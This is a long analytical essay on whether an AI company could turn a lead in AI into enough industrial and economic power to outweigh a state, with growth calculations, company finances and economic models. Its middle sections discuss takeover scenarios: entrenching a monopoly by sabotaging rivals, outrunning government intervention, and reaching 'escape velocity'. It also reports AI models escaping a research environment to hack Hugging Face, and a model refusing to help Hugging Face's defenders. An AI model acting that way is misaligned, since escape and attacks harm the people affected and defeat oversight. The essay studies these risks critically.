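# Turning a Lead in AI into Industrial and Economic Power: What a Firm Would Need and How Long It Would Take

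## What it would take for a firm to outweigh a state

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) sell intellectual work such as software, research, design and planning. A company far enough ahead of everyone else at this work might eventually rival a government in power, and several people close to the industry take that possibility seriously. But it could be better at this work than every other organisation and still own hardly any factories, mines or power stations. Whether it could acquire them, and do so before anyone stopped it, is a practical question, and parts of the answer can be calculated.

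AI has moved fast enough to make the question worth asking now. As of December 2026, AI agents (programs that work through a long task without a person directing each step) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproven since 1859. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

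An AI can design a better rolling mill or find a cheaper alloy, but somebody still has to dig the ore, build the furnace, connect it to a power station and wait for the metal. Producing electricity and missiles also takes physical work and time. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, describes thinking and physical equipment as complements in the economic sense, so a firm with nearly all of the thinking and little of the equipment cannot produce much of a country's output alone.

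A firm has a cognitive lead when its AI does thinking work better or more cheaply than anyone else can. Physical capital means the factories, machines, power plants, buildings, robots and computer hardware that people use to produce things. Conversion is the process of turning a cognitive lead into ownership or control of physical capital and its output. A firm's host state is the state in whose territory and under whose law it mainly operates, which for Anthropic and its largest American rivals is the United States.

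Writers on the subject also describe two "explosions", which are easy to confuse. In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, the improved AI makes further improvements, and ability rises very quickly. Much of this could happen in software, on existing computers. In an industrial explosion, automated factories build more automated factories, and physical output grows very quickly. The usual measure of this growth is doubling time, the time that a stock of capital or a flow of output takes to double. A stock that doubles every year is eight times as large after three years and about a thousand times as large after ten. An intelligence explosion could come well before an industrial one, and a firm trying to turn its lead in AI into industrial power would be doing so in the period between them.

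### How much would be enough

To outweigh a state can mean several things, and they lie very far apart.

The least demanding is to become a supplier that the state would struggle to replace. If ministries, armed forces and big companies all run on one firm's models, the firm can hold out for better terms, and a government that punishes it also hurts itself. Governments have noticed. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Partly in response, the British government began to assess what losing the top American models would cost its consumers and businesses, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

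The June episode also shows how little this kind of power amounts to by itself, since Washington decided which foreigners Anthropic could serve. Customers can also switch suppliers. In July 2026, Kahn reports, AI models belonging to Anthropic's rival OpenAI broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff first tried to defend it with a leading American model, which refused because it could not tell a defender from an attacker. They then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Signal / Noise's *The Highlander Doesn't Own the Highlands*, a newsletter piece on Anthropic's position, cites the incident as a reason to keep such a model in-house. A firm has reached the supplier level when its host government backs down in a serious dispute because it cannot do without the product. If the government's main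 departments could move to a rival within weeks, the firm has not reached that level. Either way, the firm needs almost no physical capital of its own.

The firm would next have to out-produce the host state in industry and arms, with its own plants making more metal, machinery, chips, electricity and weapons than the rest of the country combined. Its power would then no longer depend on anyone needing its software. It could equip a large force or cut off one's supplies, and it could keep expanding if its customers left. An analyst would look for plants that the firm owns outright and whose output, in tonnes and megawatts, grows much faster than the national total for several years running. A firm is not making progress toward this if its spending soars but the capacity delivered lags or belongs to someone else.

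The highest bar is to produce more than the rest of the world combined. It interests Davidson because it offers a peaceful route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The threshold is half of world output because everyone else can trade with one another, and while their combined economy is larger than the firm's, it may also grow faster. A sign that a firm was approaching this bar would be its share of the world's physical capital rising towards half, a level no private firm has come close to.

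### What a state has besides output

All of these levels measure production or dependence, but a state also has other sources of power. It can tax output that it did not produce. It makes and enforces laws, including those that determine who owns a factory, who may build on a piece of land and who may connect to the grid. It also has soldiers and police.

If a firm built twice as much industrial capital as the rest of its host country while the courts, the tax office and the army still functioned, it would be the country's largest taxpayer and most tempting target for nationalisation. Its plants would add to the state's strength. To outweigh the state, the firm would have to be able to refuse the state's demands by making enforcement too burdensome, gaining control over the people who enforce them, or having its own armed force. Industrial output would help with each of these but would not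 guarantee any of them.

Conversely, a company has gained the powers of a state without any lead in production. London merchants founded the English East India Company in 1600, under a royal charter, to trade with Asia. For a century and a half it mostly bought goods made by others and shipped them home. Its rise to power began in 1757, when its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal. In 1764 they defeated a later ruler of Bengal along with the Mughal emperor, who the following year granted the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who won territory that yielded more taxes. It also spent some of the revenue on the textiles it exported, so Bengal's taxpayers were in effect funding its trade. In time it commanded an army of well over a hundred thousand men.

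The East India Company never became independent of the British state. When it ran short of cash in the early 1770s, Parliament lent it money in return for some supervision, which it tightened in 1784. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the Company's territories and army. An official who watched only for factories would have missed the Company's rise, and an official today would do well to watch also for a firm that acquires the right to tax, police or run territory.

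### One trillion dollars, doubled nine times

Davidson ends the Forethought essay with a short section on how a single company might meet the highest bar. He describes a two-stage scenario, which he labels speculative and tentative throughout.

First, the company gets a monopoly on frontier AI, the most capable AI at the time. Perhaps it is the first to automate AI research and so makes rapid progress in algorithms. It could then entrench itself by buying most of the world's AI computing hardware, lobbying for favorable rules, or even sabotaging its rivals with cyberattacks. Meanwhile, it fights antitrust cases in court and tries to make the government too reliant on its services to break it up. As long as this works, the company controls close to 100% of the world's thinking work, adjusted for quality.

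In Davidson's second stage, the company has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a competitor catches up. Buying that much would take too long. He estimates that the world's productive physical capital is worth about $400 trillion. A company that spent $1 trillion a year, which he notes is more than the US government spends on physical capital, would need two centuries to buy half of it.

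So the capital has to reproduce itself. Davidson assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion of capital and, generously, that it has nine more months before its lead runs out. Eight doublings would bring the stock to $256 trillion, which is too little, but a ninth would bring it to $512 trillion, which is enough. The company's factories, robots and power plants would have to build a full second set of themselves every month for nine months, until they outnumbered everyone else's.

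Davidson thinks a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably would not. He estimates that physical capital would double in about a year once AI reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly the ability to do any thinking job a person can do), so nine doublings would take about nine years. He sees some advantages for a company over a country. It is more likely to act as one body, and so to make only trades that help it pull ahead, and its technology would leak less. But it would have to get through the whole process without the government stepping in, and the government would have strong national security reasons to intervene.

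In a note added later, Kahn is less sceptical. He now thinks the AI to consider is what a firm would have just after a software intelligence explosion, which is well beyond AGI. More capable AI should find faster ways to build and copy machinery, which makes a sufficiently short doubling time more plausible. The correction is reasonable, but it mainly affects the doubling time. The firm would still need its monopoly, its first $1 trillion and a passive government. Kahn cites a Bloomberg story that put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion in August 2026. At that rate, $1 trillion is about fifteen years of sales before subtracting any costs, though the rate had grown more than sevenfold since the end of 2025.

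### The same sum against one state

A firm can outweigh one government without out-producing the whole world. Davidson's calculation is easy to adapt to a single country, as long as it assumes that the country grows too.

Suppose the firm and the country each grow at a steady, continuously compounding rate. The firm catches up when its faster growth has closed the initial gap, which gives

time = ln(ratio) / (firm's growth rate − state's growth rate)

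where "ratio" is the country's capital divided by the firm's at the start, and ln is the natural logarithm. "State" here stands for the whole national economy outside the firm, private business included, because that is what a government can tax and mobilise. Take the firm's $1 trillion again, and set it against about $50 trillion of fixed assets in the United States. The ratio is 50, and ln(50) is 3.91. Capital that doubles every year grows at a continuous rate of ln(2), or 0.693. If the country grows at 3%, the difference is 0.663, and 3.91 divided by 0.663 is 5.9. The firm needs about six years.

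The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times and for Davidson's figure for the world. In every case, the firm starts with $1 trillion and everyone else grows at 3% a year.

| Doubling time of the firm's capital | Time to pass $50 trillion | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |
| 1 year | 5.9 years | 9.0 years |
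| 2 years | 12.4 years | 18.9 years |
| 5 years | 36 years | 55 years |

The size of the target matters much less than how fast the firm's capital doubles. The world's capital is eight times that of the United States, which is three doublings, so a firm that doubles its capital every year would need about three years longer to match the world than to match the United States alone. Slowing the doubling time from one year to two would add more than six years, even for the United States. With a doubling time of 23 years, the firm would only keep pace with a country growing at 3%.

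Both capital figures are rough, and they probably measure different things. Davidson's $400 trillion is for "productive" physical capital. The $50 trillion is a round working number for US fixed assets, which in national accounts include houses, roads, government buildings, military equipment and software. With all housing included, the total would be well above $50 trillion. The two figures give the United States one eighth of the world's capital, while Forethought puts its share of world output at about a quarter. Countries differ in how much capital they use per dollar of output, but a twofold gap looks more like a difference in definitions. If the United States held a quarter of the $400 trillion, the target would be $100 trillion and the time to reach it would rise from 5.9 years to 6.9.

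The target could arguably be lower, because the $50 trillion includes houses and shopping centres, which do not make weapons. If only a tenth of it were plant useful for heavy industry and arms, the firm would pass that $5 trillion in less than two and a half years.

About six years is a fair central estimate if capital doubles annually, though the accounting could shift it by a year or so and the choice of what to count could shift it by rather more. The larger doubts concern what the formula leaves out. It assumes that the firm's capital starts doubling on the first day, that all output goes back into growth, and that no part or material ever runs short. If the first plants take two years to build, the total rises to eight years. A firm with improving AI might shorten each doubling, and if each took 10% less time than the last, the total would fall to about four and a half years. The formula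 also leaves out government intervention, such as sending in inspectors or troops in year two.

### Could one company end up alone? The 2026 exchange

An investor and Anthropic employees argued about this publicly in August 2026. Gavin Baker, chief investment officer of the investment firm Atreides Management, said on the *All-In* podcast that several people he trusted had told him that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said "Anthropic might be the only private company in the world at some point". Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?* quotes Baker and the first response, from Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who called the statement "completely false". Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's head of communications, called it nonsense.

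Baker thanked Douglas for setting the record straight but stood by his wider point. He wrote that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it because it fitted what Amodei says in public. His underlying worry was that a few companies and governments would end up controlling powerful AI, which he thought more dangerous than spreading it widely. David Sacks, a co-host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, called the alleged ambition hubristic and accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. As Kahn reports, Sacks also pointed out that Amodei himself never directly addressed the quotation.

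In a long post on X, Amodei wrote that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", and that regulation has little to do with it. He attributed this to the scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models improve as developers put more resources, above all computing power, into them. Open-weight models help somewhat, in his view, but they shift power towards "those with the most compute and chips". He rejected the idea that the choice is between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely. He favours rules that bind the leading firms hardest and spare those catching up, and gave as an example a California law, SB 53, that exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Kahn adds that Amodei distinguished a tendency to concentrate economic power from a future in which only one or a few companies exist.

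The original claim is weak evidence of what Amodei believes, because it came second-hand from people Baker did not name and two Anthropic employees flatly denied it. The two sides' agreement that AI could concentrate power dangerously is more useful. They disagree about whether regulation would increase or limit that danger.

The forum essay *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* links the plausibility of a single company becoming dominant to speed. It assumes that some Anthropic staff find this outcome believable, which Douglas denied, but its reasoning does not depend on that. It argues that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon's France and imperial Japan did well while they moved faster than their enemies could unite, and failed once they slowed down. Given time, even the United States and the Soviet Union joined forces against Nazi Germany. A company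 would reach "escape velocity" if its power became self-sustaining before the threatened parties could recognise the danger, organise and act. The essay suggests that superintelligence could make this possible within about four years, and that the same transition spread over ten would be much less likely to produce a dominant firm. One commenter adds that the winner might be a single firm because copies of one company's AI may coordinate better than AIs from different companies do, which would weaken the frictions that normally stop large organisations from growing.

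The argument about speed is sound, though the six-year figure for annual doubling falls between the essay's two cases without clearly matching either. However, the essay's evidence for how fast a firm can gain power is Anthropic's revenue, which rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $47 billion in five months. Software sales can grow that fast because copying software costs almost nothing. Napoleon had an army, and the essay does not explain how a firm would turn revenue into the means to resist one.

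Anthropic's own position shows how far an AI firm is from outweighing a state. Amodei says power goes to whoever has the most computing hardware. Yet Signal / Noise, citing SpaceX's stock-market filing, reports that Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. The data centre has 220,000 Nvidia processors and 300 megawatts of power. SpaceX also owns xAI, which builds competing AI models, and either party can end the lease on ninety days' notice.

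## Paying for physical capacity

To own factories, an AI firm must first make a profit from AI work. Its costs are high because a model uses computing power every time it answers a customer. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion. Excluding stock-based pay and a charitable scheme for employees, its operating profit was 15% of revenue, or about $2.5 billion. At that quarterly rate, the firm would need about a century to save the $1 trillion that Davidson's calculation starts with.

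### Selling the AI, using it or raising money on it

Selling AI services brings in money fastest. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the amount of data the models process, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers are free to leave, while its computing bills are fixed. Customers also keep much of the benefit. If a manufacturer pays $1 million for AI that saves it $10 million on design work, it keeps the other $9 million.

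A firm could instead keep its best model to itself and use it to enter other industries, such as drug design or parts manufacturing, where it would keep the whole saving. Google and Meta come closest to this, because they use AI to improve advertising businesses they already own. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned $39.2 billion in the third quarter from the division that contains Search and YouTube. But Google had its users long before it had today's models. A newcomer to drugs or steel needs time to acquire plants, licences and buyers. The firm would also give up sales, because chips used for its own projects cannot serve customers, and Anthropic has told investors that demand exceeds its supply of computing.

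The third choice is to raise money from investors who expect later profits. In November 2026 Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The amount Anthropic raised equals eight years of its adjusted profit at the third-quarter rate. A listed company can also pay for acquisitions with its own shares. Media reports before the offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). At the lower valuation, Anthropic could buy $150 billion worth of manufacturers with new shares equal to a tenth of the company, if the sellers accepted shares as payment.

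Raising money is by far the most powerful of these options for a firm in a hurry, but it works only while outsiders believe the profits will come.

### What the companies earn and spend

The table covers the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, except for Anthropic's capital figure, which covers January to June. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from press accounts of what it told investors, collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's capital figure comes from *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Meta published its own revenue and profit (Meta, 2026), and its capital spending comes from *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

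| Company | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $10 billion | –$10.9 billion (adjusted) | Relies heavily on cloud companies' computing |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | $0.5 billion in six months |
| Alphabet (Google) | $127.6 billion | $40.6 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Meta | $64.6 billion | $13.0 billion | $34.9 billion |

The revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is probably smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. Meta's profit would have been $9.9 billion higher without a legal settlement with US states.

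OpenAI and Anthropic own little plant. Alphabet and Meta pay for theirs mainly from advertising, but that income is no longer enough. Alphabet's quarterly free cash flow, the cash its business generates minus capital spending, was –$9.1 billion, its second negative quarter in a row, and Meta's was –$2.1 billion. Alphabet made up the difference by issuing $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of new shares. OpenAI expected to use up $25 billion of cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027, according to *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), and had promised cloud companies an estimated $665 billion by 2030.

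Unlike the others, Elon Musk's companies already own large factories. Cars and batteries brought in most of Tesla's roughly $95 billion of revenue in 2025, when the company earned about $3.8 billion and spent about $8.5 billion on capital investment. SpaceX builds rockets and satellites, and its lease to Anthropic could bring in $45 billion by May 2029, according to inter.capital. Musk also plans a chip factory, Terafab. His companies have more of the industrial capacity needed for conversion than any AI laboratory, though other firms have the strongest models.

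### Why a lead may not stay profitable

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. If prices fell as fast, AI work that sells for $1,000 today would sell for about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Whether they do depends on competition. When several firms can do the same job, they bid the price down towards the cost, and customers get the saving.

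Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% in the same period, helped by what Bloomberg called aggressive price cuts, but it lost more than a dollar for every dollar of sales. Companies can still charge a high price for the newest models because older ones cannot do the same work. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so companies can charge that price for each new ability only for a short time.

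Countries face a similar problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* argues that those leading in AI models will not necessarily gain the most from them, because others can adopt the technology without developing it.

A monopoly could earn much more than a firm with competitors. Suppose a job costs $1,000 when people do it and $10 in computing when an AI does it. Competition between two equally good AI firms would push the price towards $10, but a single firm with no rival could charge $900 and keep $890. If it took over work that people do for $2 trillion a year and charged 90% of that, it would make almost $1.8 trillion before other costs, and could pay for Davidson's starting capital within a year. It would need enough computing power to do all that work, and a government that allowed the prices. It would also have to stay ahead, because a rival that could do last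 year's jobs for $50 would take away most of the profit on them.

Google shows that a lead in software can stay profitable for decades. A US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. In the third quarter of 2026, the division that includes Search kept about 41% of its revenue as operating profit. Users' habits and paid placement on phones and browsers protected Google's lead, as well as good technology. A company that uses AI through a programming interface can often switch suppliers far more easily. Anthropic's adjusted margin of 15% is much closer to the competitive case than to the monopoly, though growth and expensive short-term computing hold it down.

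### Buying, building or contracting

AI firms have mostly got their capacity by contract. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, compared with the $482 million it had spent on property and equipment that year. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes a plan for the company to set up its own data centres, though Anthropic leases the chips and other companies run the buildings. When Anthropic signs a long lease, the developer can use it to borrow the money for construction, as Global Data Center Hub explains, so Anthropic can secure a great deal of capacity without paying for it up front.

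Renting computing capacity gives Anthropic the right to use it on agreed terms, and little else. Some contracts oblige Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the computing. Certain power and data-centre agreements last 20 years, with no limit on the fuel costs that suppliers may pass on, while one set of equipment leases lasts five. A landlord in financial trouble, or under pressure from the government, could interrupt supply. Contracting for manufactured goods also leaves a firm dependent on its supplier, because the manufacturer keeps the plant and the skilled workers and may decide which customers to supply first in a shortage.

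Buying a manufacturer gives much more control. The new owner gets working machines, trained staff, permits and a grid connection at once, and can decide what the plant makes and how far to automate it. But competition authorities can block a large purchase, sellers usually want more than the market price, and the plant's layout suits human workers. A purchase also adds nothing to total capacity, so it brings the firm closer to out-producing the rest of its country only by moving existing capacity from the rest of the country to the firm.

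Investors with links to AI have taken first steps toward acquiring physical capacity. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, was co-leading Project Prometheus, a start-up with $6.2 billion to develop AI for engineering and manufacturing. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Bezos was in early talks to raise $100 billion for a fund that would buy manufacturers and automate them with AI. The talks may not lead to any purchases, and even the full $100 billion would be only a tenth of Davidson's starting sum. SoftBank, a Japanese investor with a large stake in OpenAI, agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB for about $5.4 billion. Profits from selling AI would not be the main source of the money for either Bezos or SoftBank.

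Building creates new capacity and gives the firm the most control, since it can design the whole plant around its own machines. It is also the slowest option, because the firm must find a site, get permits and power, and wait for equipment. A firm in a hurry would probably buy existing capacity first and use it to help build more.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 investors became less willing to assume that the future profits would arrive. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. Chip shares lost about a quarter of their value over October and November.

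A lower share price takes no cash out of a company, but it makes the next funding round more expensive. If the price falls by 25%, the company has to issue a third more shares to raise the same amount. The effect can also spread, because AI companies own stakes in one another. Alphabet booked a gain of $99 billion in the second quarter on its holdings in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, then a loss of $8.7 billion in the third, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026).

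Even so, investors were evidently still willing to pay for a lead in AI while they were selling much else. Two weeks after the worst day, Anthropic, the leading firm, completed its record share sale, and its shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price while US indexes were at seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

A slump of several years would be harder to withstand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, so the company has to keep growing or draw on its reserves to meet those obligations. Before the share sale, it had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit,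 enough to get through a bad year or two. EconoTimes also quotes Amodei as saying in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario that it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

### How long to reach $1 trillion outside data centres

Alphabet already had $1,003 billion of assets at the end of September, but that total includes cash, shares in other companies and many data centres. A data centre is physical capital and helps a firm keep its cognitive lead, but it produces only computation. Its owner could reuse the land and the power connection for a factory, but not the chips, which account for much of the cost.

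Suppose Alphabet wanted $1 trillion of plant that could make other things. At its third-quarter rate, its capital spending is $205 billion a year. The table shows how long Alphabet would take to reach $1 trillion, assuming that it started from nothing, nothing wore out and every plant was ready as soon as Alphabet paid for it.

| Share of capital spending on other plant | Spending stays level | Spending doubles every year |
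|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4.9 years | 2.1 years |
| One tenth | 49 years | 5.1 years |

Wear makes the slower cases take even longer. If a tenth of the plant wears out each year, the 4.9 years become 6.7. If Alphabet put only a tenth of its spending into other plant, it would never reach the target, because repairs and replacements would use up that budget once it had $205 billion of plant.

Alphabet's capital spending has doubled over the past year, but it could not keep doubling for long. In the fastest case, it would reach about $900 billion a year, compared with current revenue of about $510 billion. In the case where Alphabet devotes a tenth of its capital spending to other plant, the total would have to reach $7 trillion a year, more than a fifth of US output.

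If Alphabet spent everything on other plant, it would build no more data centres and would probably lose its place among the leaders in AI. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it has also made $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031, so it could not redirect all its money. Five to seven years is therefore about the best that one of the richest companies in the world could do at its present level of spending. After that, a firm with $1 trillion would need about six more years to overtake the United States.

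### Signs of success or failure

Much of the evidence that a firm is turning its AI lead into physical capacity will appear in its accounts. The firm is making progress if it earns an operating profit for several quarters after paying for all its computing, while the price of AI work keeps falling, and if it spends a growing share of that profit on plant other than data centres. A firm investing $100 billion a year of its own cash in such plant would spend $1 trillion in about a decade. Large acquisitions of manufacturers would be an earlier sign, especially if the firm paid in cash or if sellers chose its shares over cash.

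A firm is in financial trouble if it has to cut prices to keep growing, or sells new shares to pay for leases it has already signed. Landlords and lenders may notice first, and ask for larger deposits or for guarantees from a richer partner.

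## How much AI adds to existing factories and workers

A firm that owns factories can use its AI in them at once, long before it has robots to replace the workers. AI can schedule the machines, trace defects to their causes and tell each worker what to do next. This doesn't add machines or workers, so the gain depends on how far better thinking can make up for a shortage of either.

### What unlimited thinking can do

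Economists call two inputs complements when more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is roughly the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below 1, a shortage of one input caps output however much they have of the other. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts the elasticity between labour and capital today at no higher than 1, so the scarcer of the two holds output back.

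A constant-elasticity production function puts numbers on this. Let C be the amount of cognitive work and P the amount of physical work, machines included, with both set to 1 today. Let s be the share of costs that goes on cognitive work. Then

output = [s × C^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s) × P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ at 0.5, this simplifies to 1 / (s/C + (1−s)/P). If cognitive work is half of all costs, doubling it raises output by a third, and multiplying it by ten raises output 1.8-fold. An infinite amount only doubles output, because s/C falls to zero while (1−s)/P stays the same.

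In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) show that, in general, unlimited work of one kind raises output by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula to several shares, starting with the 2% of the US economy that they attribute to software.

| Share of costs that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
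| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Two thirds | 1.6 | 3 | 27 |

At an elasticity of 0.3, replacing a third of all inputs gives a gain of 19%, and replacing half gives 35%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a summary of a related article by Jones, instead gives 19% as the gain from replacing half.

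The elasticity matters even more, and economists disagree about it. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. The estimates they cite for labour and capital as a whole range from 0.3 to 0.7, and they argue that the figure for individual tasks must be lower. They also point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously. One would expect this if computing became cheap while other inputs stayed scarce.

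Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work* puts the elasticity far higher. When about a third of US workers switched to working from home in 2020, output fell by only 9.2%, which suggests that remote work can readily replace in-person work. The essay estimates that people could do 34% of job tasks remotely, and assumes that half the workers displaced from those tasks by AI move to other tasks. Automating the remote tasks then roughly doubles output at an elasticity of 0.5 and raises it more than tenfold at an elasticity of 10. But the pandemic mainly showed that many people could do their usual desk work at home, a reading Epoch AI acknowledges. Employers did not replace physical workers such as welders with more desk work, so 0.5 or less is the safer assumption for factories.

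### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that people still do "weak links", since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that even a computer that does mathematics instantly needs someone to choose the problem. Large gains therefore have to wait until nearly all tasks are automated.

In their model, automation produces ideas and ideas make more automation possible, so growth accelerates, but slowly. If AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and output explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. A newer draft apparently raises the 2040 figure to 13%. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%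 by 2040, thinking that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

The model's logic is more reliable than the dates it predicts. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". On their main estimate, machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points. A firm with AI far beyond today's might also depart from the historical pattern entirely.

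Unlimited thinking could also improve the physical work itself, for instance by finding a way to cast in one piece a part that workers now weld from ten. The formula leaves this out by holding P at 1. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, estimate that the effect is small at first. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but the extra research raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by then, because research also needs physical work and its benefits take decades to build up. They think this is probably a lower bound because the model omits some of the ways research speeds up automation. The doubling in the worked example is best read as the limit under today's production methods.

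### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for slow gains in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between advances in AI, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which organisations change how people work. Adoption is limited by how fast people and institutions can change, and safety requirements slow it further where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity is one of their examples. Factory owners gained little from merely swapping a steam engine for an electric motor, and the large gains came after they redesigned the whole plant around electric power. In Senate testimony, Rinehart (2026) dated the end of that transition to the 1940s, about sixty years after the first public power stations.

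In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replies that slow adoption can delay an industrial boom but cannot prevent it. Binder compares AI workers to an influx of skilled labourers, whom employers can use without inventing a new kind of factory. There is some support for this comparison in desk work. In an August 2026 survey reported in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five US workers said they now give AI tasks that they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

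A few years of delay would matter to a firm that leads its rivals by months. Binder calls such a delay a "rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, which is reasonable if the question is whether the boom will ever happen. Owning the plants would shorten the delay, because the firm would not have to persuade anyone else to adopt its AI, but it would still have to rearrange the machines and retrain the staff.

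### If the freed workers move

Binder also responds to the problem of weak links. If one task in 20 still needs people, he argues, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks can do the one that remains. For example, if 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, each task has five. Once machines do 19 of the tasks, all 100 workers can do the last one, which then gets 20 times as much labour as before.

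The 20-fold figure assumes that tasks cannot replace one another at all. If they can to some degree, the gain is larger. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate that if every input moves to the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), where f is the fraction of tasks left and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With a tenth of tasks left and an elasticity of 0.5, output rises 100-fold. They warn that this assumes infinite input on the automated tasks. If AI supplied only nine times as much input as before, output could rise tenfold at most.

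Much of the gap between Jones and Binder comes from whether workers move to the tasks that aren't automated. With 95% of tasks automated and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a 3.6-fold rise in output if no workers move. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a 72-fold rise, exactly 20 times as much, if all workers and other inputs move. Jones and Tonetti's appendix includes the same effect, because automation there concentrates labour on fewer tasks.

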